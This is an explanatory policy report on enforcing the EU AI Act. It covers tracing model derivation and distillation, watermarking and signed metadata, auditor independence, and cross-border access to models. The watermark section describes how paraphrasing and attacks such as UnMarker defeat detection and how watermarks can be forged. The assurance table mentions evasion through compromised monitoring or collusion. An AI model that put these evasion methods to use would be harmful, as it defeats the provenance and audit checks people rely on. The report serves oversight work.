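Companies sometimes reveal a model's origin by accident. In March 2026 a user noticed that the internal name of Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, referred to Kimi, a model from China's Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi.

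Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is harder to prove because the two models need not share weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its evidence came largely from its own account records, which outsiders cannot check. Such records can show that somebody collected answers, but not that a particular model was trained on them. Outputs in which a model calls itself ChatGPT are even weaker evidence, since the model could have picked this up from ChatGPT text on the web.

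Watermarks may eventually help regulators check whether a model was trained on another model's output. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues found that a model trained partly on another model's watermarked text picks up a faint trace of the watermark. With access to the new model's weights, they could detect the trace even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

### Who is the provider of a modified model

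Whether a model was derived from another matters legally because the AI Office has to know whom to ask for documents. The European Commission says that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Technology's Legal Edge describes this threshold as a presumption and says the significance of each change is assessed case by case.

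Cursor said Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power used to train Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as Kimi's, far above the one-third threshold, and the Commission would presumably hold Cursor responsible for Composer 2 on the EU market. But this is Cursor's own figure, and checking it would require Cursor's training logs and a reliable estimate of the computing power used to train Kimi.

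Freshfields explains that when a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. This can produce odd results. Suppose a European company uses 10^23 operations to modify a model that took 10^24 to train. It has used only 10% of the original compute, so it is not presumed to be a provider. If the original developer had kept its figure secret and nobody could estimate it, the company would be presumed to be a provider, because 10^23 is three times the fallback threshold.

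The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider apparently remains responsible even for changes it did not make. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points to an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. A European firm that lightly retrains a Chinese model and renames it could therefore count as a provider. The official should ask both companies for documents until one of them accepts responsibility.

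### Marking what AI produces

Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI made or manipulated it. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or leave the input substantially unchanged. It applies immediately to systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026, and to older systems from 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

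Organisations that use AI have separate duties to label deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so the anonymous article about the minister would be lawful without a label if a publisher had edited it and taken that responsibility.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) requires images, audio, video and formatted documents to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs neither.

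The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the marking code includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must convince individual market surveillance authorities that their own methods are adequate.

#### Signed metadata

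IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, says that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata. C2PA is an open standard for attaching a record of a file's origin, with a fingerprint of the content and a digital signature. If anyone changes the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The signature shows who made the record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

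The metadata is easy to lose because screenshots don't preserve it and many platforms strip it from uploads. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on five platforms that had promised to label such material. The platforms labelled only about 30% of them correctly.

#### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. In one well-known method for text, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before it chooses each token. It then slightly favours green tokens, which anyone with the key can count.

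Ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, the chance of at least that many in unmarked text is about 1 in 75,000. In a text of 40 tokens with the same green share, the chance is about 4%, too high to justify an accusation. This helps explain why the code requires watermarks only for free text longer than 200 tokens. If somebody paraphrases the 200-token text and the count falls to 110, the chance rises to about 9%, and the detector can no longer tell it from ordinary writing.

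Image watermarks survive ordinary compression better than a determined attack. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, an attack that needs no access to the detector. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of images. Attackers can also forge watermarks. In the same year Andreas Müller and colleagues transferred certain watermarks to other images using one marked example, so a politician's opponents could make a genuine photograph look fake. Microsoft researchers who assessed 60 combinations of techniques in February 2026 also warned that genuine content could be made to look fake, and were most confident in signed metadata combined with a watermark.

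Bontcheva and colleagues accept that no single technique is good enough. They require signatories to test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks, but do not set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own. The official should therefore ask for the false-positive rate and the detection rate after each kind of change.

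### What outsiders can verify alone

| Question | With public access | With word probabilities or weights | With the company's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Extraction of memorised text; a website's own server logs | Membership and dataset inference; copyright traps | Data searches; full crawler logs; proofs of training |
| Derivation | Planted phrases; leaked model names | Weight comparison; the training-order test, with the original developer's help | Compute used for the modification; records of distillation |
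| AI output | Signed metadata; public detectors | In some cases, watermark traces in a model trained on marked text | Optional logs of generated content |

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a company trained a model on a particular work, but they can hardly ever prove that it did not. The Danish newspaper has a strong case without the company's help if it extracts several long, distinctive articles from the model. If it extracts nothing, someone has to examine the company's records to verify its denial.

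Outsiders depend on the companies' own detectors to check outputs. Signatories must offer detection free of charge, except to heavy users of smaller services, and must give media organisations, independent researchers and authorities free access without volume limits. They may restrict unreliable text detectors to verified experts, a group that includes the media. They must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each company's tool in turn.

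The editor with the article about the minister can therefore submit it to the Californian company's detector, if the company has signed the code. She can also download the result as a signed file with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the text, which would be useful in court. If the detector finds no watermark, the chatbot may still have written the article, because paraphrasing could have removed the watermark. The author could also have used an open-weight model with the watermark switched off.

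## When an auditor counts as independent

Like the Danish editor with the company's detector, the official in Brussels has to rely on someone else's work when she receives an audit report. She can repeat some of the tests herself, but for the rest she has to decide how far to trust the auditor. The word "independent" on the cover doesn't help her much. It is more useful to ask:

- Who chose the auditor?
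- Who pays?
- Who controls the scope, including the time and the access?
- Who decides what to publish?
- What ties remain, such as shares, friendships, past jobs or the hope of future work?

An auditor can be financially independent of AI companies and still have other ties to them. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff. But METR discloses that its access to unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some of their employees, and some of its staff have close friends or partners at the companies.

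### Four arrangements compared

| | Laboratory's contractor | Accounting firm under the Digital Services Act | Expert appointed by the Commission | State institute with voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The laboratory | The platform | The Commission | The government, but the company must agree to take part |
| Who pays? | The laboratory, or a charity | The platform | The Commission | Taxpayers |
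| Who controls the scope? | Whoever has more bargaining power | The law; the firm chooses its methods | The Commission | The institute and the company, by agreement |
| Who decides what to publish? | Depends on the contract | The platform must publish, but may redact | The Commission | The institute, within its agreement with the company |
| Which ties remain? | Future work and access; former colleagues | Next year's fee | Older contracts; possible later jobs | Future access; the government's own interests |

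The contractor is usually the weakest of the four on scope. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and had to examine less than it had planned. Four days is a fifth of the time that the Code of Practice considers appropriate for most tests. SecureBio at least published how its time and testing were cut, so readers can give its results less weight.

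Doing other business with the same client can also compromise an auditor's independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. An unfavourable report could therefore cost Accenture that work as well as the evaluation contract.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act addresses some of these problems by setting conditions for the yearly audits of very large platforms. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result, but the platform still decides whether to hire the same firm again. As *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) sets out, the report must end in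 an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The platform can redact the public version, but the Commission gets the full text.

An expert appointed by the Commission doesn't depend on the provider's goodwill for access or payment. But she has less freedom to publish than many contractors, because the AI Act's confidentiality rules bind her and the evaluation belongs to the Commission.

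Britain's AISI is free of commercial pressure but can't force a company to hand over a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors who depend on voluntary access may avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. AISI's 2026 reports on attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that its dependence on access has not stopped it from publishing such findings, although outsiders can't know how many it has withheld.

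A public body also has to be independent of its own government. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) treats independence from industry and independence from states as separate requirements for a United Nations panel. The distinction applies to AISI too. In 2025 the British government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because it wants their technology in public services. The Commission also has its own interests, and an official who has publicly accused a company may hope the expert she appoints will agree with her.

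### An experiment on who pays

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The plants already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half continued to choose and pay their own. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

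Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles of soot and dust. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, and many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

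The lesson about incentives very probably applies to AI, because a laboratory that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor next time, just as the plants could. The effect may not be the same size, though. An engineer can return to the same chimney and compare a second reading with a legal limit, but the AI Act sets no limit on how often a model may misbehave, and two careful teams can get different results from the same model. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and would achieve little if there were only three teams and two of them already worked for the company.

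The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show what central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A European version should probably include both. The AI Office could, for instance, have a second team repeat a random tenth of the first team's tests.

Brundage and colleagues discuss several possible sources of money, including a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and insurers, but don't choose between them. Insurers have good reason to want accurate reports because they pay when things go wrong, though they may take little interest in harm that their policies don't cover.

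### Laws that leave the decision to the company

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use software to select job applicants to have an independent auditor check it for bias each year. Companies decide for themselves whether this requirement applies to them. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

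*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law leaves the auditor to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules don't specify whether to examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. The law also doesn't require an employer with a poor ratio to do anything about it. Employers have complete discretion over whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

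In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or under 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without a report might not use such software or might have decided that its software was exempt. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

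The AI Act itself gives companies less room to exempt themselves, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. The Code of Practice is a closer parallel, because signatories judge for themselves whether they qualify for one of its exemptions from outside testing. But they must explain that judgment to the AI Office, so its officials can at least count the companies that claim an exemption, which the students in New York could not do.

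American states differ on whether to require outside audits of AI developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new frontier model. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft, so a developer that involved no outsiders can apparently comply by disclosing that. Illinois's SB 315 aims to make outside audits compulsory. In September 2026, NPR reported that no law yet mandated outside evaluations, so there is little experience by which to judge such a requirement. The results from Gujarat are a reason for caution if developers still choose and pay their auditors under a mandate.

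### The first platform audits

Europe has more experience with compulsory audits of online platforms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors under Article 37 must assess compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance", a term from financial auditing. Much of the work went to accounting firms. For example, *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a study of how these auditors choose their samples, lists reports by EY on Google Search and Pinterest.

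*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same duties in the first audit reports on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. These duties included the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling and the duty to explain how recommendations work. The methods differed significantly between platforms, and the auditors often lacked technical depth when they assessed AI systems.

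The auditors had followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that originated in financial auditing. Under it, an auditor inspects documents, watches procedures, interviews staff, seeks confirmation from third parties and repeats some of the company's checks. This works well for a payroll system that does the same thing every month, but a recommendation system changes constantly and treats each user differently, so a check on one day may be a poor guide to how the system behaves the next.

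Relying on what the platform says about itself is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok still explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". Even an independent auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion if she had used these explanations as evidence of how the system works.

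Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the platform shows them. To check the advertising ban, for instance, an auditor could set up accounts for invented teenagers with different interests and see whether the advertisements match them. AI evaluators already do something similar when they test models directly, so this weakness should be less serious for AI audits. It would return if the AI Office accepted an accounting firm's review of a laboratory's paperwork in place of tests.

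The study covers only four platforms and relies on published reports, which may not describe everything the auditors did. It also does not show that the platforms' fees caused the weak methods, because a firm with no conflicts of interest could still have lacked the engineers to do better.

### The rules for the Commission's experts

Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 govern the experts who evaluate models on the European Commission's behalf. Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, management, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert has done for it, and the expert's contracts with the provider concerned "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months.

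The Commission weighs these factors when it judges independence, and none of them automatically excludes an expert. Suppose the Commission wants the university researcher to evaluate the Californian company's model, and one of the company's competitors paid her for a study eight months ago. The Commission has to take that contract into account but could still appoint her. If the contract had ended 14 months ago, the Commission could consider it but would not have to, because of the words "at least".

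Every appointed expert must also make a declaration of interest. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the scientific panel, determines its content. The expert must declare anything that could compromise her independence or reasonably appear to do so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. That wording is broad enough to cover a job offer from the company or a husband's shares in it.

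Members of the scientific panel also may not work for a provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission must publish their declarations, but Article 3 does not extend that duty to other experts. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the independence of an evaluator who doesn't sit on the panel. The Commission could easily solve this by publishing all the declarations, with private details removed.

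Article 4 gives the Commission several ways to find experts. It can build a standing list through a call for expressions of interest, then choose people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts through the EU's procurement rules. A list makes sense when companies change their models every few weeks, because a separate competition for each evaluation could take longer than the model stays in use.

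A provider that believes an expert lacks the required independence or expertise may submit "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert falls short, and Article 3 does not suspend the evaluation in the meantime. The provider would probably submit its objections anyway, so that it could use them if it later challenged a fine.

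An expert must stay independent during her appointment, but Article 3 sets no waiting period before she can take a job with the company she evaluated. The same regulation does require outside advisers who see the Commission's unredacted file on a provider's behalf to report if they join that provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. That duty is meant to protect secrets, but a similar one for evaluators would show whether companies were rewarding helpful evaluators with jobs.

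### Scoring the evaluators that companies hire

Separate rules will apply to evaluators whom companies engage under the Code of Practice. The AI Office presented its proposed rules to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. The office wants to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to evaluate models, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

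Participants were broadly positive, but they asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes its position as provisional. Participants were selected partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some were probably helping to set the criteria they would be scored on. This is hard to avoid in a small field, but the Office has reason to seek advice from people who study conflicts of interest in medicine or accounting.

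Much will depend on whether a high score for skill can make up for a low one for independence. Suppose each is scored out of ten. A team of former laboratory staff gets nine for skill and two for independence, while a university group gets five and six, so both total 11. If the AI Office also required at least four points in each category, only the university group would qualify.

The evaluators already have a voluntary standard of their own. AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. It asks, among other things, whether anyone on the evaluation team works for the provider or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that such questions miss many of the conflicts that matter:

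- **Recent and future jobs:** An evaluator who left the company last month, or is negotiating to join it, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one member of METR's team was in talks about a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.
- **Competitors:** The standard bars financial control by the provider under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements do not establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.
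- **Future access:** An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of another invitation, and no question about current employment would reveal this.

Bak-Coleman's examples show conflicts of interest but not altered findings, so they don't establish his conclusion that these evaluations are "clearly captured". His comparison with other fields is stronger. The Commission's rules for its own experts already cover ties to competitors and contracts from the previous year, so the AI Office could reasonably expect the same of evaluators paid by companies. Evaluators' fear of losing future access is harder to regulate, but requiring companies to report which evaluators they dropped, and why, would at least make retaliation visible.

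### Assurance levels

Independence alone does not determine how much weight an audit can bear. Brundage and colleagues combine it with time and access in their four AI Assurance Levels, and their requirements for independence rise with each level:

| Level | Typical duration | Independence | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Standard disclosure of conflicts | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
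| 2: moderate | Months | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and several sources of income | Sophisticated fraud; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Money from a source other than the company; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

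At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing through an ordinary interface produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, she could add that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules. She would need level 3 to state that the company had disclosed all its large training runs. The cost estimates are very uncertain, as the paper acknowledges.

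The scale shows the official which part of an audit keeps it from reaching a higher level. A contractor whom the laboratory pays can't get beyond level 2, even with full access to the weights. An expert appointed by the Commission meets the payment condition for level 3, but a two-month evaluation would still fall far short of that level. METR's six days at OpenAI are hard to place on the scale because METR read internal records that many level 1 auditors would never see, but had much less time than is assumed even for level 1.

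The paper proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. This would help at every level. A laboratory that refused to show its logs could no longer expect the report to leave the subject out.

### Whether strict rules would leave enough auditors

People skilled enough to audit an advanced model often gained that skill at one of the companies they would be auditing. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that auditors need real expertise, which "probably" means their careers have crossed with those of the people they assess. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in AI companies, and some can't sell them quickly because the companies are private.

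Suppose an engineer left OpenAI in January 2026. A 12-month rule would let her evaluate its models from January 2027, but a 48-month rule like *PNAS*'s would bar her until January 2030, when much of her knowledge of its training methods would be out of date. Limits on income can be just as restrictive. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need ten clients to stay within 10%, but the AI Office sent its safety questions to only about ten companies with the most advanced models.

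The European Union also restricts membership of its scientific panel by nationality. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each country should normally have at least one member. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubts that every small country has a suitable expert and would rather appoint people who have tested advanced models themselves. The rules do let the Commission leave a country out if nobody suitable applies.

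This is a good argument against excluding everyone who has worked in the industry, but a weaker one against strict rules for the people who lead an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, but that recent employees could work under them on narrow technical tasks. The engineer from OpenAI could build the test environment and explain the logs, and someone without her ties could decide what the results mean. The lead auditor would need to know enough to notice if the engineer had steered the audit away from something.

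Changing who chooses and pays the auditors does not have to reduce the number available. The researchers in Gujarat got more honest reports from ordinary licensed auditors, without first finding people who had never worked for a factory. If the AI Office assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund, it could safely be more lenient about a job that ended 18 months ago than if the laboratory had picked the evaluator.

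## Legal limits on auditing a company outside the EU

An auditor whom the Commission chooses and pays still has to get at the model, which may be in California or Hangzhou. The legal argument that she can runs like this:

1. The AI Act binds every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.
2. Such a company must give the Commission access to the model when the Commission requests it for an evaluation.
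3. A company that refuses risks a fine and the loss of the European market.
4. The Commission can therefore audit any company that wants to sell in Europe.

The argument works well against the Californian company, which sells a closed model to European customers and has an office in Dublin. It works less well against a company that keeps its model out of Europe, gives the weights away, has nothing to lose in Europe, or is forbidden by its government to answer.

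### Models that stay off the EU market

Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, even if they are established elsewhere and have no office or servers in the EU. EU product law has long worked this way. For example, a Chinese toymaker has to meet European safety rules for the toys it sells in Europe.

A company can avoid the duties by keeping its models off the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 give people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models.

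The Commission's guidelines cover part of this problem. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The official can then question the company, but it did not train the model and probably can't explain how Meta did.

The Act also applies to companies abroad if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, but it has no such rule for models. A model that only American customers can use therefore seems to be outside the Commission's authority, even if it is very good at finding flaws in software that European hospitals run.

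Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in roughly that position in July 2026, when only approved American organisations could use it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes Fable 5, which Anthropic released widely, as the same model with more restrictions. If Europeans could buy Fable 5, the Commission's one decent counter-argument would have been that the underlying model was already on the EU market under another name. Anthropic could have answered that it had never supplied the unrestricted version there, and no court has decided the question.

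### The representative in Europe

Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must give it whatever is necessary to demonstrate compliance. The AI Office may write to the representative instead of the provider.

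If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. That notice could be a valuable tip. But the representative may be the provider's own subsidiary, or a firm that would lose a client by resigning. It also faces little risk if it does nothing, because Article 101, on general-purpose models, mentions only providers, whereas the Act does provide for fines on the representatives of companies that make high-risk AI systems.

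The copy in Dublin also includes only the documentation. The weights and the logs of the 500 test runs stay in California.

Some foreign developers don't need a representative. Article 54 exempts models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model carries systemic risk. This could cover several Chinese models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training data. For DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If V3's licence meets the conditions, DeepSeek doesn't need a representative in the EU to hold its documentation on the model.

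### Fines against a company with nothing in Europe

National courts in every member state can enforce a fine from the Commission. If the Californian company doesn't pay, the courts can seize money in its European bank accounts or payments its European customers owe it.

European regulators can do very little to a company without European assets. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of EUR 90.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that European data protection law did not apply to it. It has ignored the fines, according to the campaign group noyb. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so the authorities can't simply collect the money in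 the United States. The Dutch authority responded by examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

How effective the threat of losing the European market is depends on what that market is worth to the company. A company with a third of its sales in Europe will probably open its model to the Commission's experts, but one that offers a free chatbot and earns nothing from it there may prefer to leave.

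If the company neither cooperates nor leaves the EU market, the Commission needs help from other businesses. Article 93 allows it to request measures from providers but doesn't mention app stores, payment firms or internet companies. Berlin's data protection commissioner had a similar problem in 2025, after she told DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, so she reported the app as illegal content to Apple and Google, which then had to decide whether to remove it.

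#### Open weights after a ban

A provider can delete a model's download page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Users can publish those copies again, often compressed or under a new name. If the Commission ordered a model off the market, banks and hospitals would probably stop using it because their own supervisors would ask about it, but a criminal who already had the file would not.

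Open-weight models are much easier to test. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Chinese open-weight models on offline computers. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, confirmed the tests but hasn't disclosed which models the agency tested or how. ENISA doesn't need the developers' permission, and they can't see what it asks the models. The AI Office could use the findings as evidence. Webtekno expects them to give the Office the power to act, but it already has that power under the AI Act.

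A downloaded model comes without the records of its training and testing, and it may differ from the version on the developer's servers.

### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot. It asked which personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

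The argument that EU data protection law didn't apply was weak, because the law covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians were using the chatbot. On 30 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered both companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but many people could still open DeepSeek's website, and anyone could download the model's weights.

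The Garante restricted the service within days but learned very little about it. That should worry officials who want to know how a model works, because a ban does not provide that information.

DeepSeek cooperated in a second Italian case. In June 2025 the competition authority opened an investigation into whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. DeepSeek offered to improve the warnings, and the authority made the offer binding and closed the case around the turn of the year. The company had apparently decided that European law applied to it after all, at least when it only had to improve its warnings. It might decide differently if the AI Office asked for its training logs. The Office's August requests also went to Chinese companies, and their replies will be a better test of whether such companies will comply.

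### Searches abroad and the Nuctech case

Under international law, governments have fairly wide freedom to make rules about foreign conduct that affects them at home, but almost no freedom to act on another country's territory without its consent. The Commission can therefore fine a company in San Francisco for withholding a document, but inspectors sent to take it from the company's office would be trespassing. Chinese law also forbids foreign bodies from collecting evidence in China without permission. Even in Europe, officials have a right to enter a company's premises only in cases about AI systems.

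The Commission has more power to obtain data held abroad when someone in Europe can access it. In April 2024 its inspectors searched the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's law on foreign subsidies. They demanded certain employees' mailboxes, which were stored on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries said that handing them over could break Chinese law, including criminal law, and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the Commission's decision.

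The court's president refused in August 2024. He held that companies active in the EU must obey EU law, and that they can't avoid an inspection simply because they store their data elsewhere or because another country's law obstructs it. He also wasn't convinced that Chinese law ruled out compliance altogether. The vice-president of the Court of Justice dismissed Nuctech's appeal in March 2025.

Both orders dealt with whether to suspend the demand while the case continued. Judges take only a first look at the legal arguments at that stage, so a full judgment could differ. The facts were also easier than in most AI cases, since the mailboxes belonged to employees of the European subsidiaries. The Californian company's test logs belong to the parent company, and its Dublin staff may be unable to open them.

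The official should therefore find out what the Dublin staff can access. If an engineer there can open the logs, the company would struggle to argue that European regulators cannot obtain them.

### When another country's law forbids the answer

#### China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office may not count as such a body, but a cautious company would assume that it does.

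Suppose the Commission asks a developer in Hangzhou for its safety-test logs and Beijing refuses permission to hand them over. If the developer withholds the logs, it risks a European fine of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of its turnover. If it hands them over, it risks a Chinese fine of up to 5 million yuan, or roughly EUR 600,000, and the loss of its business licence. The European fine is much larger, but being unable to do business in China would be worse, so the developer would almost certainly obey Beijing.

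Evaluators can partly avoid the Chinese restriction, which concerns data stored in China, by running an open-weight model on a server in Europe. This creates new logs outside China, but evaluators still won't have the developer's own logs.

#### The United States

The United States has no comparable general ban, but it can use export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and a year later it restricted two models by letter.

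*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. The Commission could not have avoided the directive by sending its experts to the United States.

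Hoefer points out that export law has clear rules for sending someone a file but not for letting someone query a model. Evaluators in Brussels could keep testing through an ordinary interface if only the weights count as an export, but they would need American approval if each answer counts as well. The directive barred all access, so in practice the stricter interpretation applied.

The grounds for such controls matter just as much. The US government could restrict only models that can do something other available models can't, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Hoefer notes that nearly every advanced model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. Under the broader approach, European auditors would be most likely to lose access to the models they most want to test.

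Wilfully breaking American export controls carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years, so an executive who could not comply with both those controls and the Commission's request would probably refuse the Commission. Article 101 allows a fine only if the company acted "intentionally or negligently", and the company could argue that its refusal was neither. The Nuctech orders suggest that foreign law alone is no excuse, but an American order that names the company and the model is much stronger evidence than Nuctech had.

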